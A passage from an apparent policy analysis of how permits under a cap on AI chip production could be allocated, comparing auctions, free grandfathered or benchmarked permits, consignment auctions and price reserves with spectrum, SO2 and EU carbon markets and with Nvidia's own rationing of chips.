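| Auction | 233 | Mostly the Treasury | Licences left idle when winners defaulted |

### Bidding on everything at once

Mobile licences are often worth more together than apart. Suppose a national phone company values licences for the north and south of a country at 30 each, but at 100 together, because its customers travel. A local company would pay 40 for the north, and another would pay 45 for the south. The national company should get both licences, since they are worth 100 to it and only 85 to the others.

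If the government sells the north first, the national company has to bid more than 40 for a licence worth 30 on its own, before it knows what the south will cost. A cautious bidder would drop out, and 15 of value would be lost.

The FCC responded with the simultaneous multiple-round auction, which puts all the licences on sale at once. In each round, companies bid on whichever licences they like, and the FCC then announces the highest bid on each. A new bid has to beat the standing one by a minimum amount. A company that bids on too few licences early loses the right to bid on many later. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes with no new bids, and each winner pays what it bid. The national company can therefore watch both prices rise and switch to other licences if one becomes too expensive.

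The FCC's sale of 99 mobile-phone licences ended in March 1995. Sprint won licences in 29 of the 51 regions it needed for national coverage, and began offering service by the end of that year. Similar licences sold for similar prices, which suggests that bidders used what they saw during the auction.

The format reduces the risk of ending up with half a network but doesn't remove it. Suppose the local company in the south would pay 65 instead of 45. The national company has already bid 40 for the north when the price of the south passes 60. If it stops, it may be stuck with a northern licence that cost 10 more than it is worth alone. It loses less by continuing and paying 105 for a pair worth 100. A bid for the whole package would solve the problem, because the company could offer up to 100 for both licences and otherwise get neither. The FCC rejected package bids in 1994, partly because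 the number of possible packages grows so fast, reaching 1,023 with only ten licences.

Identical chip permits can be sold more simply than spectrum licences, because a bidder cares how many it gets but not which ones. A clock auction or a sealed uniform-price auction will do. A bidder could still win too few permits, since a developer that has planned a data centre for 100,000 chips may have little use for 60,000. In a clock auction, it could avoid this by asking for 100,000 until the price became too high and then dropping to zero. That might leave some permits unsold, and the auctioneer would need a rule for selling them. If a government sold separate permits for processors and for high-bandwidth memory, bidders would face the same difficulty as with spectrum licences, because neither component is much use without the other. Issuing one permit for each finished accelerator would avoid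 this.

Identical permits would also make some kinds of collusion harder, because bidders would have fewer ways to signal to each other. In the early American auctions, bidders used the last digits of their bids to tell rivals which licences they wanted. A bid of $36,000,326 could signal an interest in licence number 326. The FCC now makes bidders choose from preset amounts, and in 2008 it began hiding who had bid. In a chip auction, large buyers could still cut their demand together.

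### Five licences in Britain, five in the Netherlands

Six European governments auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones in 2000 and raised very different sums. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) reports that Britain and Germany each raised more than 600 euros per inhabitant, while Italy raised 240, the Netherlands 170, Austria 100 and Switzerland 20. Investors' declining enthusiasm for 3G during the year can't explain the Dutch result, because the Dutch auction took place between the British and German ones.

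Britain had four mobile operators and sold five licences, so at least one newcomer was certain to win. The government also reserved one of the five for newcomers. Nine newcomers bid against the four operators, and the auction raised £22.5 billion after 150 rounds.

The Netherlands also sold five licences, but it already had five operators. A licence was worth more to a company with existing customers and masts, and in an open auction such a company could outbid any newcomer. Strong outsiders made deals with the operators instead of bidding against them. The only newcomer to take part was a weak one, Versatel. Telfort, one of the operators, threatened to sue Versatel for damages if it kept bidding, arguing that Versatel expected to lose and could only be trying to raise its competitors' costs or gain access to their networks. Versatel gave up. The government had expected almost 10 billion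 euros and got less than 3 billion.

Ken Binmore and Klemperer, the economists who led the design of the British auction, had worried about the same problem. When they expected to have only four licences to sell, they planned to hold open bidding until five companies were left and then ask those five for sealed bids. An existing operator can't raise its offer in response to a newcomer's sealed bid, so the newcomer has some chance of winning and a reason to enter. Once a fifth licence became available, they could rely on open bidding alone.

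Switzerland's sale of four licences failed because companies were allowed to join forces. In the last week before the sale, the field shrank from nine bidders to four. Nobody had to outbid anybody, so the licences sold at a low reserve price.

The Dutch problem would be milder among chip buyers. With a million permits on sale, a small company could win a few hundred without displacing Microsoft. An auction among chip designers looks more like the Dutch case, because everyone would expect Nvidia to win. If AMD thought Nvidia would top any bid it made, it might not bid, and the permit price would fall from the $15,000 estimated earlier to the reserve. Sealed bids would give AMD more reason to compete, but bidders could not learn from one another as they would in open bidding.

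### Winners who could not pay

In 1996 the FCC sold a block of mobile licences that it had reserved for small companies. Winners could pay over ten years, with only interest due in the first four. The interest rate was about 6.5 percent, when such companies would normally have paid around 14 percent. Bids were more than twice as high as in the previous year's sale.

These terms made a high bid a cheap gamble, which deposits and prompt payment are meant to prevent. If the licences lost value, a company could file for bankruptcy and ask a court to reduce its debt. NextWave, the largest winner, bid $4.8 billion and went bankrupt. The FCC tried to take back the licences and resell them, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency couldn't cancel them over an unpaid debt while the company was in bankruptcy. NextWave eventually returned some licences and paid $1.6 billion in cash, most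 of it in 2004. Another winner, GWI, bid about $1.1 billion and got a court to cut the bill to $200 million.

Most of the spectrum in this block and a similar one didn't reach working phone companies until 2004 or 2005. Hazlett and colleagues put the cost to consumers at $65 billion or more, which is more than the $52.6 billion the FCC raised in all its auctions through 2008. They support auctions and blame the subsidies and credit terms, but concede that if the loss is counted against auctions, the reform as a whole may have done more harm than good. The $65 billion estimate depends on how much cheaper calls would have been with the extra spectrum, so it is much less certain than the revenue figure.

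The FCC has since stopped lending to winners. Its *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) gives the rules for its latest sale, which closed on 23 June 2026. Winners had to have 20 percent of their bids on deposit by 13 July and pay the rest by 27 July, and they got no licence until they had paid in full. A winner that defaults owes any shortfall when the licence is resold, plus 20 percent of the lower of the two winning bids. A company that defaulted on a $100 million bid for a licence that later sold for $70 million would owe $44 million, made up of the $30 million shortfall and 20 percent of $70 million.

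The sale raised $3.57 billion for 200 licences. Seventeen companies qualified to bid and seven won. Verizon accounted for $3.16 billion of this, according to Inside Towers' *Big 3 Are Big Winners in Auction 113*. The FCC had issued 199 of the licences by 26 August, according to its *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Grants Auction 113 Licenses* (2026). The stricter rules evidently worked this time, but they had not always been enough. The same spectrum went on sale in 2014, but winners defaulted or bidders withdrew their offers, and the FCC had held it ever since, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC’s AWS-3 spectrum auction*.

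### Who bears the cost of a high bid

Most economists reject the warning, often made by phone companies, that expensive licences would mean expensive calls. The payment is a sunk cost, meaning one that a company can't recover whatever it does next. A company charges whatever price brings in the most profit, and that price is the same whether its licence cost $1 billion or nothing. Similarly, a landlord who inherited a flat charges as much rent as a neighbour who paid a high price for an identical one.

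Kwerel (2000), an FCC economist, tested whether companies pass the cost of licences on to customers in *Spectrum Auctions Do Not Raise the Price of Wireless Services*, using mobile-phone prices in the 30 largest American markets from 1985 to 1998. The original licensees had paid nothing, but many later sold their licences. If buyers passed on their costs, prices should have risen after a sale. Average prices were 12 percent lower in the three years after a sale than in the three years before, compared with a 10 percent fall in markets without a sale. Between the year before and the year after, prices fell by 5 percent with a sale and 8 percent without.

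The data show no clear effect of licence costs on prices in either direction. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because price changes ranged from a fall of 45 percent in San Diego to a rise of 19 percent in Philadelphia, and buyers may have picked markets where they expected prices to hold up. Kwerel called the analysis preliminary. Still, a large effect would probably have been visible.

The amount of spectrum in use seems to matter far more. Before the auctions, each area had only two mobile operators. New licences brought in competitors, and average revenue per minute fell from over 50 cents in the early 1990s to 6.4 cents in 2007.

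For chips, this means the cap, not the auction, would raise the price of computing. In the example, a million buyers pay $40,000 per chip whether the last $10,000 goes to Nvidia or to the government. Cloud customers would then pay the price that balances their demand with the number of chips running. The auction would raise that price only if its reserve price were so high that companies made fewer chips than the cap allows. This could happen because a permit is a sunk cost only after a company has bought it, so a company that finds permits too expensive can decide not to buy.

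Whether auction payments reduce investment is harder to settle. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001) extends the sunk-cost argument to investment, arguing that a company that owns a licence will build a network if the expected revenue exceeds the cost of building, whatever it paid for the licence. This assumes that lenders will finance any project that is worth its cost. Suppose a company borrowed $5 billion for a licence that is now worth $2 billion. A network would cost $1 billion and add $1.5 billion to the company's value, bringing it to $3.5 billion. But the company would still owe its old lenders $5 billion, so a new lender who ranked behind them would get nothing back. Nobody would lend, and the company wouldn't build the network even though it would be profitable.

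Kwerel and Strack concede that financial distress can halt construction, and that the delay may be significant if legal disputes drag on, but they expect the investment to happen eventually, under new owners if necessary. They also point out that some winners' share prices and credit ratings fell, which suggests investors didn't expect them to recover their bids from customers. That is a fair argument about prices, but a lower credit rating also makes it more expensive to borrow money to build a network.

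NextWave's case doesn't settle the dispute, because cheap credit encouraged the company to overbid. A developer that paid cash for a chip permit would be less likely to do the same. But it would still have to raise the money, and a start-up pays more to borrow than Microsoft does. Congress made that argument in 1993 for helping small bidders. Hazlett and colleagues reply that investors avoid such companies because they are poor investments. Either explanation could be true of a start-up with an untested AI model, and an auction would shut it out in both cases.

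### A new batch every year

A spectrum licence lasts for many years, but an AI chip is obsolete within a few, and a yearly cap would bring a new batch of permits each year. Mistakes in a chip auction would therefore do less lasting damage. If bidders colluded one year, the government could raise the reserve price the next. The Netherlands, by contrast, had sold 3G licences that ran for well over a decade.

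Holding the auction every year would also help bidders keep prices down. The same few hyperscalers would meet each time and learn roughly what the others wanted. One that held back this year could expect its rivals to hold back next year, and could punish them with high bids if they didn't. Companies can't make that threat in a sale held once in ten years. Hiding bidders' identities, as the FCC now does, would do less to prevent this coordination with only five or six plausible large buyers.

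Delay would do much more harm with chips than with spectrum. Idle spectrum is still fully usable later, but an advanced chip factory can't make up a lost year of production under a yearly cap. A 720-day hearing or a 412-day lottery would last longer than the one-year permit it was meant to award. If a bankrupt winner tied up a tenth of the permits in court for a year, a tenth of that year's chips might never be made.

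Chips also take months to manufacture, so a government would have to sell permits early enough for winners to order from Nvidia and for Nvidia to book production at TSMC. Bidders would then have to guess the value of chips that hadn't been made yet.

Politics could also disrupt the auction schedule. The FCC's June 2026 auction was its first in four years. Neenan (2026), in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*, reports that Congress had let the agency's general authority to hold auctions lapse in 2023 and authorised this sale as a one-off. Congress has since restored that authority, and Blackman (2026), in *Spectrum supercycle*, reports plans for further auctions in 2027 and 2028. Phone companies could tolerate the gap because their existing licences remained valid. If the authority to sell chip permits lapsed for a year, the government would have to stop production,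 suspend the cap or give the permits away.

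## Giving permits free by past share

The usual way to give permits away is grandfathering. Each company gets free permits in proportion to what it made, bought or used in some earlier period, so a hyperscaler that bought 40 percent of the accelerators sold before the cap would get 40 percent of the permits. Established companies prefer this to paying at an auction, and a government may need their support to pass a cap. A chip vendor follows much the same rule, without a law requiring it, when it serves its old customers first in a shortage.

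### Settling the shares

*AI Cap-and-Trade* gives the basic formula as A = γ × H, where A is the number of permits a company gets, H is the quantity it made, bought or used in the past, and γ is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. If companies bought 2 million chips in the year before a cap of 1 million, γ is 0.5, and a hyperscaler that bought 800,000 gets 400,000 permits.

H is difficult to choose. If the government counts purchases, the permits go mostly to cloud companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing, would get few permits for the rented chips they use. If it counts installed chips, owners have a reason to leave worn-out processors plugged in. If it counts computation, companies can run pointless jobs to raise their share, and an inspector would struggle to tell these from failed experiments. If the government gave the permits to chip designers instead, it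 would presumably count sales. Nvidia would then get most of the permits, and AMD could expand only by buying permits from Nvidia, however good its next chip was.

The base years matter just as much. Suppose company A bought 300,000 chips in each of the last two years, while company B bought 100,000 and then 500,000. If the first year is the base, A gets three-quarters of the permits the two companies split. If the second year is the base, A gets three-eighths, and if the government averages the two years, A gets half. Each company will lobby for the base years that give it the largest share.

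A base year that is still running is far worse than one that is already over, because buyers can still change how much they buy. Suppose a government announces that this year's purchases will determine each buyer's share for the next five years, and buyers expect permits to be worth $10,000 each. Five years of permits are then worth $50 billion, and every chip bought this year earns an equal share of that. At a price of $30,000, buyers would normally take 2 million chips. Now they would take about 3.45 million. The last chip is worth only about $15,500 to its buyer to use, but it also brings about $14,500 in future permits.

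The extra 1.45 million chips are more than a year's output under the cap. A real rush would be smaller, because TSMC couldn't expand that fast and the glut would reduce the value of later permits. Still, the policy would at first speed up the growth of computing it was meant to slow. Choosing a base period that ended before anyone expected a cap would prevent this.

Unless the government sets some permits aside for newcomers, they have to buy what their competitors got free, because they have no past purchases. If the set-aside permits are free, established companies have a reason to create subsidiaries and present them as newcomers, much as people posed as phone companies to enter the FCC's lotteries. Letting a company keep its permits after it shuts its data centres pays it for doing nothing, but taking them away gives it a reason to keep a failing data centre open.

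### Updating and benchmarking

Shares based on old purchases soon become outdated in an industry that changes as fast as AI. The government can update them, but then companies have a reason to manipulate the new baseline. If each chip bought this year earns a permit next year, a permit is worth more than the one chip it allows. A company that values using a permit this year at $10,000, and expects next year's permit to be worth the same, will pay almost $20,000 for one today. A start-up that might not exist next year will place little value on the future permit, so a hyperscaler can outbid it even when the start-up would make better use of the chip now.

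The European Union's carbon market requires factories and power plants to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. López Hernández (2026), in *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, explains that a plant's number of free permits changes only when its average output over two years moves at least 15 percent from its historical level. A plant with a baseline output of 100,000 tonnes can average 86,000 and keep its full allocation, but at 84,000 it loses some. This gives a plant near the threshold a reason to make a little more than it can profitably sell.

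Benchmarking gives each company permits equal to its output times a standard rate, instead of basing them on its own past use. Suppose two steel mills each make a million tonnes a year, but one emits 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and the other 1.5 million. Grandfathering at 0.9 times past emissions gives the dirty mill 1.8 million permits and the clean one 1.35 million. A benchmark of 1.5 permits per tonne of steel gives each mill 1.5 million, so the dirty mill has to buy another 500,000 or cut its emissions.

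The European benchmark is the average emissions rate of the most efficient 10 percent of plants making a product. An equivalent rule for chips might grant a cloud company a fixed number of permits per million user requests, which would reward companies that serve their customers with less hardware. But a request can be a one-line question or a week of programming, and companies could split one job into many requests. Europe already needs 52 product benchmarks, and where none fits, officials count the heat or fuel that a plant consumes. A chip benchmark based on computation would resemble this fallback, since it would count what a company uses to serve its customers instead of the service they want.

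### Why free permits still raise prices

In the running example, designers who get all the permits free charge $40,000 a chip and keep the $30 billion margin, while the government collects nothing. Many equal designers would gain the full $30 billion because they earned nothing before the cap, whereas a single seller already earned more than that.

If buyers get free, tradable permits instead and the seller keeps its list price at $30,000, each permit is worth $10,000 and buyers gain $10 billion. As in the auction, buyers lose that gain if the seller raises its price to $40,000.

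A company that gets a permit free still counts its market price as a cost, because using the permit means giving up the chance to sell it. If a permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide sells for €20, a coal plant that emits a tonne per megawatt-hour will run only if the electricity price covers its fuel and the €20 it could have made by selling the permit. Similarly, a cloud company that uses a free permit worth $10,000 to buy a $30,000 chip gives up $40,000 in all, so free permits wouldn't make computing cheaper for its customers.

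The economists Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant measured this effect in the Spanish electricity market. Power companies recovered 80 percent of the cost of emissions through higher prices. This was a windfall profit because they had received their permits free, according to *Emission Costs in Electricity Markets*, a summary from Fabra's university, UC3M in Madrid.

That figure gives a rough idea of how many free permits would have compensated the power companies. A company that used €100 million worth of permits and recovered €80 million from its customers would bear only €20 million itself. Free permits for a fifth of its emissions would cover that, and any more would be extra profit. The estimate is rough because it leaves out sales lost to higher prices and the gains of nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which need no permits but sell at the higher price.

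Compensation would be harder under the chip cap in the example, because the cap halves output. Before the cap, buyers gained $20 billion a year from their chips and the seller made $40 billion in profit. With free permits and an unchanged list price, buyers gain $15 billion and the seller makes $20 billion. No division of the permits can fully compensate both, because the cap reduces their combined gains by $25 billion a year. However, a cloud provider with a large stock of older chips might need no compensation.

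### When the first owner doesn't matter

If companies can trade permits easily, the chips should end up with the same users whoever got the permits first. Suppose permits sell for $10,000 and chips for $30,000, and a chip is worth $45,000 to company A and $38,000 to company B. If B gets a free permit, it can gain $8,000 by using it or $10,000 by selling it, so it sells it to A. If A gets the free permit, it can gain $15,000 by using it, so it keeps it. The free permit makes whichever company receives it $10,000 richer, but A gets the chip in both cases.

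Hahn and Stavins (2012), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property. It is politically attractive because it means a government can set the cap first and then let legislators hand out permits to win votes, without changing total emissions or the total cost of reducing them. They also examine when the property is likely to hold in theory and in practice.

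Trading costs can keep permits from reaching the companies that value them most. If brokers and lawyers cost B $3,000 per sale, B nets only $7,000 by selling its permit, so it uses the permit itself. The chip then goes to B, which values it at $38,000, instead of A, which values it at $45,000.

The initial allocation can also strongly affect who ends up with the chips when companies are short of cash. Suppose a start-up has $35,000, can't borrow, and would get $45,000 of value from a chip. With a free permit, it can buy the chip for $30,000. Without one, it needs $40,000 for the chip and a permit, so the chip goes to somebody else. Grandfathering gives the permits to the companies least likely to be short of cash.

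Rivalry may be the most serious problem for AI chips. A hyperscaler that values a chip at $38,000 and would gain $8,000 from using its permit would normally sell the permit to a start-up for $14,000. But if the start-up's chip would take $10,000 of business from the hyperscaler, selling would leave a net gain of only $4,000, so the hyperscaler would keep the permit. A power company seldom has this problem, because one more tonne of emissions at a distant plant hardly affects its own sales. If a few AI developers are racing one another, permits could well stay with their first owners.

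### The American sulphur market

In 1990 the US Congress created a programme against acid rain that gave out free permits on a large scale. It aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how the rules covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units from 1995. From 2000 they covered about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuelled power plant in the continental United States, under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year. Each permit allowed one ton of emissions. A plant could save spare permits for later, and it paid a fine of $2,000 for every ton it emitted without a permit.

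Congress gave nearly all the permits away because the power companies, and the representatives of their customers, would have fought an auction. It also had reason to expect no windfall profits, because state regulators then set electricity prices according to each company's costs, so free permits wouldn't raise customers' bills. Cloud companies sell at market prices, as Spanish power companies did, so this safeguard wouldn't apply to chips.

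*The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, by Joskow and Schmalensee, found obvious signs that companies and states sought favours in the distribution of permits, although the pattern was more complicated than simple theories of lobbying predict. Neither chamber of Congress voted on the allocation separately. Joskow and Schmalensee simulated such votes and concluded that the actual allocation would have beaten plausible alternatives.

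The programme still cut pollution. Emissions from power plants fell 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 million to 10.2 million tons, while generation from coal rose 25 percent. Nearly every plant complied. Schmalensee and Stavins estimate that the programme saved between 15 and 90 percent of what conventional regulation would have cost, depending on which alternative rules they compare it with. The low cost was partly luck, because railway deregulation had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana.

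The evidence on independence is more mixed. In the first two years, the cost of removing another ton of sulphur differed widely between plants. In a working market, plants with high costs would have bought permits from plants with low costs until the difference disappeared. Companies lacked information about costs, and state regulation distorted some of their choices. The slow start did limited harm because the programme ran for decades and let companies save permits. If chip permits lasted a year, two years of poor trading would leave two years' worth of chips with the wrong owners.

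Generating units that began operating in 1996 or later got no permits free and had to buy them, according to the *Acid Rain Program SO2 Allowances Fact Sheet* from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which ran the programme. To make sure they could buy some, the agency withheld about 2.8 percent of the permits each year and auctioned them. The EPA's *SO2 Allowance Auctions* gives the amounts as 150,000 of 5.7 million permits a year in the first phase and 250,000 of 8.95 million in the second. The auctions also showed everyone the going price while the market was new.

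The market eventually collapsed. Schmalensee and Stavins blame court decisions and the regulations that followed, which left companies with little use for the permits. The annual auction raised only $2,877 in 2021 (EPA, 2021) and drew no bids in 2026 (EPA, 2026). Companies that had saved permits found that the government could make them worthless without taking them away. Owners of chip permits would face the same risk if a treaty lapsed or a stricter rule replaced the cap.

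### Europe's long retreat from free permits

The EU started its carbon market in 2005, also with mostly free permits. National governments relied heavily on companies' own emissions forecasts and gave out more permits than the companies needed. Companies couldn't carry unused permits from the first trading period, 2005 to 2007, into the next, so the price fell almost to zero. A chip cap could go wrong in the same way if governments set the total by adding up what companies said they needed.

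Since 2013 the EU has auctioned permits except where a specific rule allows them to be given away. Most power generators now have to buy theirs. Factories still get free permits if they might otherwise move production to countries with weaker climate rules, a problem known as carbon leakage. Companies couldn't avoid a worldwide chip cap by moving, so this argument for free permits would apply only if some chipmaking countries stayed out.

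Free allocation also has an overall limit. López Hernández explains that governments must auction 57 percent of the permits, and if companies' claims under the benchmarks exceed what remains, officials cut every claim by the same proportion. In 2013 each company got 94.27 percent of its claim, and by 2020 only 78.01 percent. If companies claimed 1.28 million chip permits under a cap of 1 million, each would get about 78 percent of its claim. The rule keeps exaggerated claims from breaking the cap, but a company that exaggerates still gains at the expense of one that doesn't.

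The EU has been slow to move away from free permits. Since 2013 its carbon market has raised more than €270 billion, while companies have received free permits worth about €255 billion, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). Free permits would still cover about 75 percent of industry's emissions on average under the benchmarks the Commission proposed in May 2026, according to Argus' *EU consults on ETS benchmark values for 2026-30* (2026).

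The dispute that followed shows how hard companies will fight over a formula. The new benchmarks would have cut free allocation in 2026 by more than 16 percent on average compared with 2021, and by 34 percent for factories whose permits depend on heat or fuel. Energy-intensive companies had already asked the Commission to suspend further cuts. Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania joined Italy in asking it to freeze the old values. Governments approved the new benchmarks in June, but only after the Commission promised more free permits, according to Makuch (2026), *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*.

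In July the Commission proposed about 80 million extra permits for users of the heat and fuel benchmarks through 2030. The European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) describes that number as the most the Commission could add without triggering the proportional cut. By November a provisional deal between the Parliament and national governments had raised it to about 120 million, worth more than €10 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU institutions agree new rules for free carbon allowances* (2026). Ceramics makers, who will get a benchmark suited to their industry, should do especially well.

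No company had to outbid another for a permit, but lobbying uses up some of the scarcity rent, and companies lobby again at every five-year update. A yearly chip cap with updated shares could lead them to lobby every year.

The Commission has also proposed that, from 2031, a company would get 80 percent of its free permits once officials approved its plan to invest in cutting emissions, and the rest only if emissions fell, according to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). A company that moved production out of the EU would have to hand back permits. The proposal would also let makers of steel, cement and a few other goods keep some free permits until 2038 instead of 2034, although the EU is introducing a carbon charge on competing imports to replace those permits.

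### Selling permits on the owners' behalf

A government can give permits away and still hold an auction. In a consignment auction, companies receive free permits but must put them up for sale, and the government gives them the proceeds. The American sulphur auctions worked this way. The rules in J. J. Keller's *73.70 Auctions* required the agency to return all the proceeds within 90 days to the power units whose permits it had withheld.

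In the chip example, a hyperscaler with 400,000 free permits would consign them to the auction and receive $4 billion at the clearing price of $10,000. Buying all 400,000 back would cost the same $4 billion. If it wanted only 300,000 at that price, it would keep $1 billion. A newcomer could buy permits without finding a competitor willing to sell, which helps with the problem of rivalry, although a hyperscaler could still outbid the newcomer to stop it from getting chips.

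Consignment also weakens the demand reduction that can distort an ordinary auction. In the earlier example, a hyperscaler gained $375 million by asking for 300,000 permits instead of 400,000. If it were also selling 400,000 permits, the lower price would reduce its sales revenue, and the same cut in its bid would leave it about $290 million worse off.

The protection is strongest when a company sells about as many permits as it buys. A company with more permits than it needs would want a high price and might bid up the last few, while one with too few would still hold back its bids. The established companies also keep the scarcity rent, as they do when the government simply gives them the permits.

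### Releasing more permits when prices rise

A price reserve is a stock of permits that the government releases when the price gets too high. It has the opposite purpose to an auction's reserve price, which keeps the price from falling too low. Companies like price reserves because they make costs more predictable, and politicians like them because a price spike can turn voters against a cap.

The EU is preparing a reserve of permits for a second carbon market, which will cover fuel for buildings and road transport. Under a deal in June 2026, officials could release 40 million permits, up from 20 million, when the price exceeds €45 a tonne in 2020 prices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal tightens carbon pricing rules to curb volatility in road transport*. The reserve contains 600 million permits, and the deal removes the date on which unused ones would have expired, according to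 Brussels Signal's *Council and Parliament strike deal on ETS2 market stability reserve* (2026).

The older carbon market has a reserve that responds to the number of permits in circulation instead of the price. It takes in permits when there are many and releases them when there are few. Officials currently cancel any permits the reserve holds above 400 million. In April 2026, the Commission proposed keeping those permits as a buffer, which ICAP says would support market stability. Keeping them could lead to higher total emissions than cancelling them.

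If the government fills a reserve by holding back part of each year's supply of permits, total output over several years stays within the limit, though output in the year of release may exceed that year's cap. If it creates extra permits for the reserve, the total rises. Moving a few million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions from one year to another makes little difference because the gas stays in the air for centuries, but timing matters more for a chip cap meant to prevent a sudden build-up of computing power.

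Suppose demand for AI rises until every buyer would pay $10,000 more for a chip. With the list price still at $30,000 and a cap of 1 million, the permit price doubles from $10,000 to $20,000. To hold it at $10,000, the government would have to issue another million permits, and output would be twice the cap. The reserve would therefore release the most permits when companies most wanted to expand, which is when supporters of a slowdown would most want the limit to hold. A small reserve would keep output closer to the cap, but it would stop controlling the price once it ran out.

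However, if Nvidia raised its chip price until permits were worth nothing, a reserve triggered only by the permit price would never release any permits, even as chips became much more expensive.

### Free allowances for running AI models

The tradable allowances in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, adapt benchmarking to AI. Companies would get them free each year to cover the electricity their computations use. The formula is

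A = O × B × C

O is a company's output, measured as the number of computations it performs. B is a benchmark for the power each computation should need. C is an assistance factor, normally 1. The regulator could raise C for a company that uses clean energy, or lower it for one that has broken the rules or abused a monopoly. In principle, the regulator could also lower C for riskier work.

A company that performs 100 units of computation gets 90 free allowances if the benchmark is 0.9 units of power per unit of computation and the assistance factor is 1. If its chips and software need 1 unit of power per unit of computation, it must buy 10 more. If they need only 0.75, it uses 75 and can sell the other 15 or save them for a later year. Bornstein and Bedi make the allowances free because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad, which they call AI leakage.

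They also show that a company would compute less under the scheme. In their model, more computation improves a company's AI but with diminishing returns, and each unit costs a in electricity and other expenses. Without the scheme, the best amount of computation is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how quickly the returns diminish. If each unit also uses up an allowance worth b, the best amount becomes

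x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, computation falls from 1 to 0.5. The second formula doesn't include the number of free allowances, so the independence property holds here too. A company that gets more free allowances is richer but computes the same amount.

The model covers only one year, though, so it leaves out a problem with updating the allowances. The more a company computes now, the more free allowances it gets next year. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's two-year average and 15 percent threshold as a possible way to measure computation, which would delay this reward without removing it. Suppose a company exactly meets the benchmark, and every extra computation this year earns it an allowance next year. If it values that future allowance at 90 percent of today's price, the effective cost of using an allowance now is 0.3 instead of 3. Its best amount of computation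 is then about 0.88, a cut of 12 percent instead of 50.

For the same reason, the scheme doesn't fix a total. If every company doubled its computation and the benchmark stayed the same, the government would eventually give out twice as many allowances. It could prevent this by cutting every company's allowances by the same proportion, as the EU does, but the formula doesn't do this. The scheme more reliably encourages companies to use less power per computation, since a company gets the same allowances for the same output and can sell any it saves.

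Bornstein and Bedi's scheme would let companies buy as many new accelerators as they liked, which a chip cap would not. The two could operate together, with the cap slowing growth in hardware and the allowances rewarding its efficient use.

The allowances also cover only inference, which means running finished models for customers. Bornstein and Bedi exempt training because they think limiting it would damage research. The exemption may be reasonable given their goals of lower emissions and wider access to AI, but it would undermine efforts to slow the development of more powerful models. Serving customers would become more expensive while training stayed free of the charge, so a company that does both would have a reason to move chips from inference to training. It would also have a reason to label inference as training, which inspectors might find hard to catch because developers now train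 models partly by having them answer huge numbers of questions.

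## How Nvidia has rationed chips in shortages

If governments capped production and did nothing else, Nvidia would keep choosing which customers get chips. It has done so for most of the time since 2023, because buyers have wanted more accelerators than it could deliver. Nvidia says it runs a simple queue at a fixed price, but no law requires this and outsiders have little way to check.

### Huang's account

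Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described how the company allocates its chips in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Jensen Huang*. Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. The forecast doesn't reserve any chips, so the customer has to place a purchase order to join the queue. Nvidia then fills orders in the order they arrive.

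The one exception to the queue order is that Nvidia may serve somebody else first if a customer's data centre isn't ready or is still missing components. Suppose company A orders 50,000 chips in January, company B orders 50,000 in February, and Nvidia has 50,000 to deliver in September. A is ahead in the queue, but if its building won't have electricity until December, B gets the September chips and A waits for a later batch. Huang said this keeps Nvidia's output moving.

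Offering more money doesn't help. When Patel asked why Nvidia didn't sell to the highest bidder, Huang said it never does so and it would be bad business practice. He said other chip companies raise their prices when demand rises, but Nvidia stands by its quoted prices. "I prefer to be dependable, to be the foundation of the industry," he said.

If order dates are unrelated to how much buyers value the chips, the queue works like the lottery in the running example, which wasted $5 billion through misallocation. The queue does better if the buyers who value the chips most order first. The exception for unready data centres also helps, since a chip in a building without power earns nothing. But this exception favours companies that can afford to build a data centre before they know when their chips will arrive, and start-ups usually can't.

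Nvidia's prices can still rise. In August 2026 the company told investors that price increases would help its profit margin recover in fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost (钛媒体). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that rising costs had led the company to revise its fiscal 2028 pricing. Neither report contradicts Huang outright. He promised to honour a price once quoted and not to exploit a surge in demand, and a seller can do both while charging the next customer more because memory has become expensive. But outsiders can't easily distinguish a price increase that covers costs from one that takes advantage of scarcity.

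### Reasons to doubt it

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, didn't believe Nvidia's account of how it allocates chips. He owns Nvidia shares but has no inside information, so he argues from how a company in Nvidia's position would behave. For a long time, he writes, buyers wanted many times what Nvidia could supply at its prices, and getting an allocation could decide whether a company survived. He argues that a seller who didn't care which customers won would have raised the price. He also thinks a strict queue would have produced a very different pattern of deliveries.

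The second argument is more interesting, though Mowshowitz doesn't say what pattern he would expect. In a strict queue, the hyperscalers could have placed enormous orders early, presumably leaving few chips for anyone else. Yet neoclouds such as CoreWeave got enough chips to grow into large businesses. That fits the common belief that Nvidia set chips aside for them, but it also fits Huang's account if the neoclouds ordered early and had their buildings ready. Determining which explanation is right would require the order dates, which Nvidia doesn't publish.

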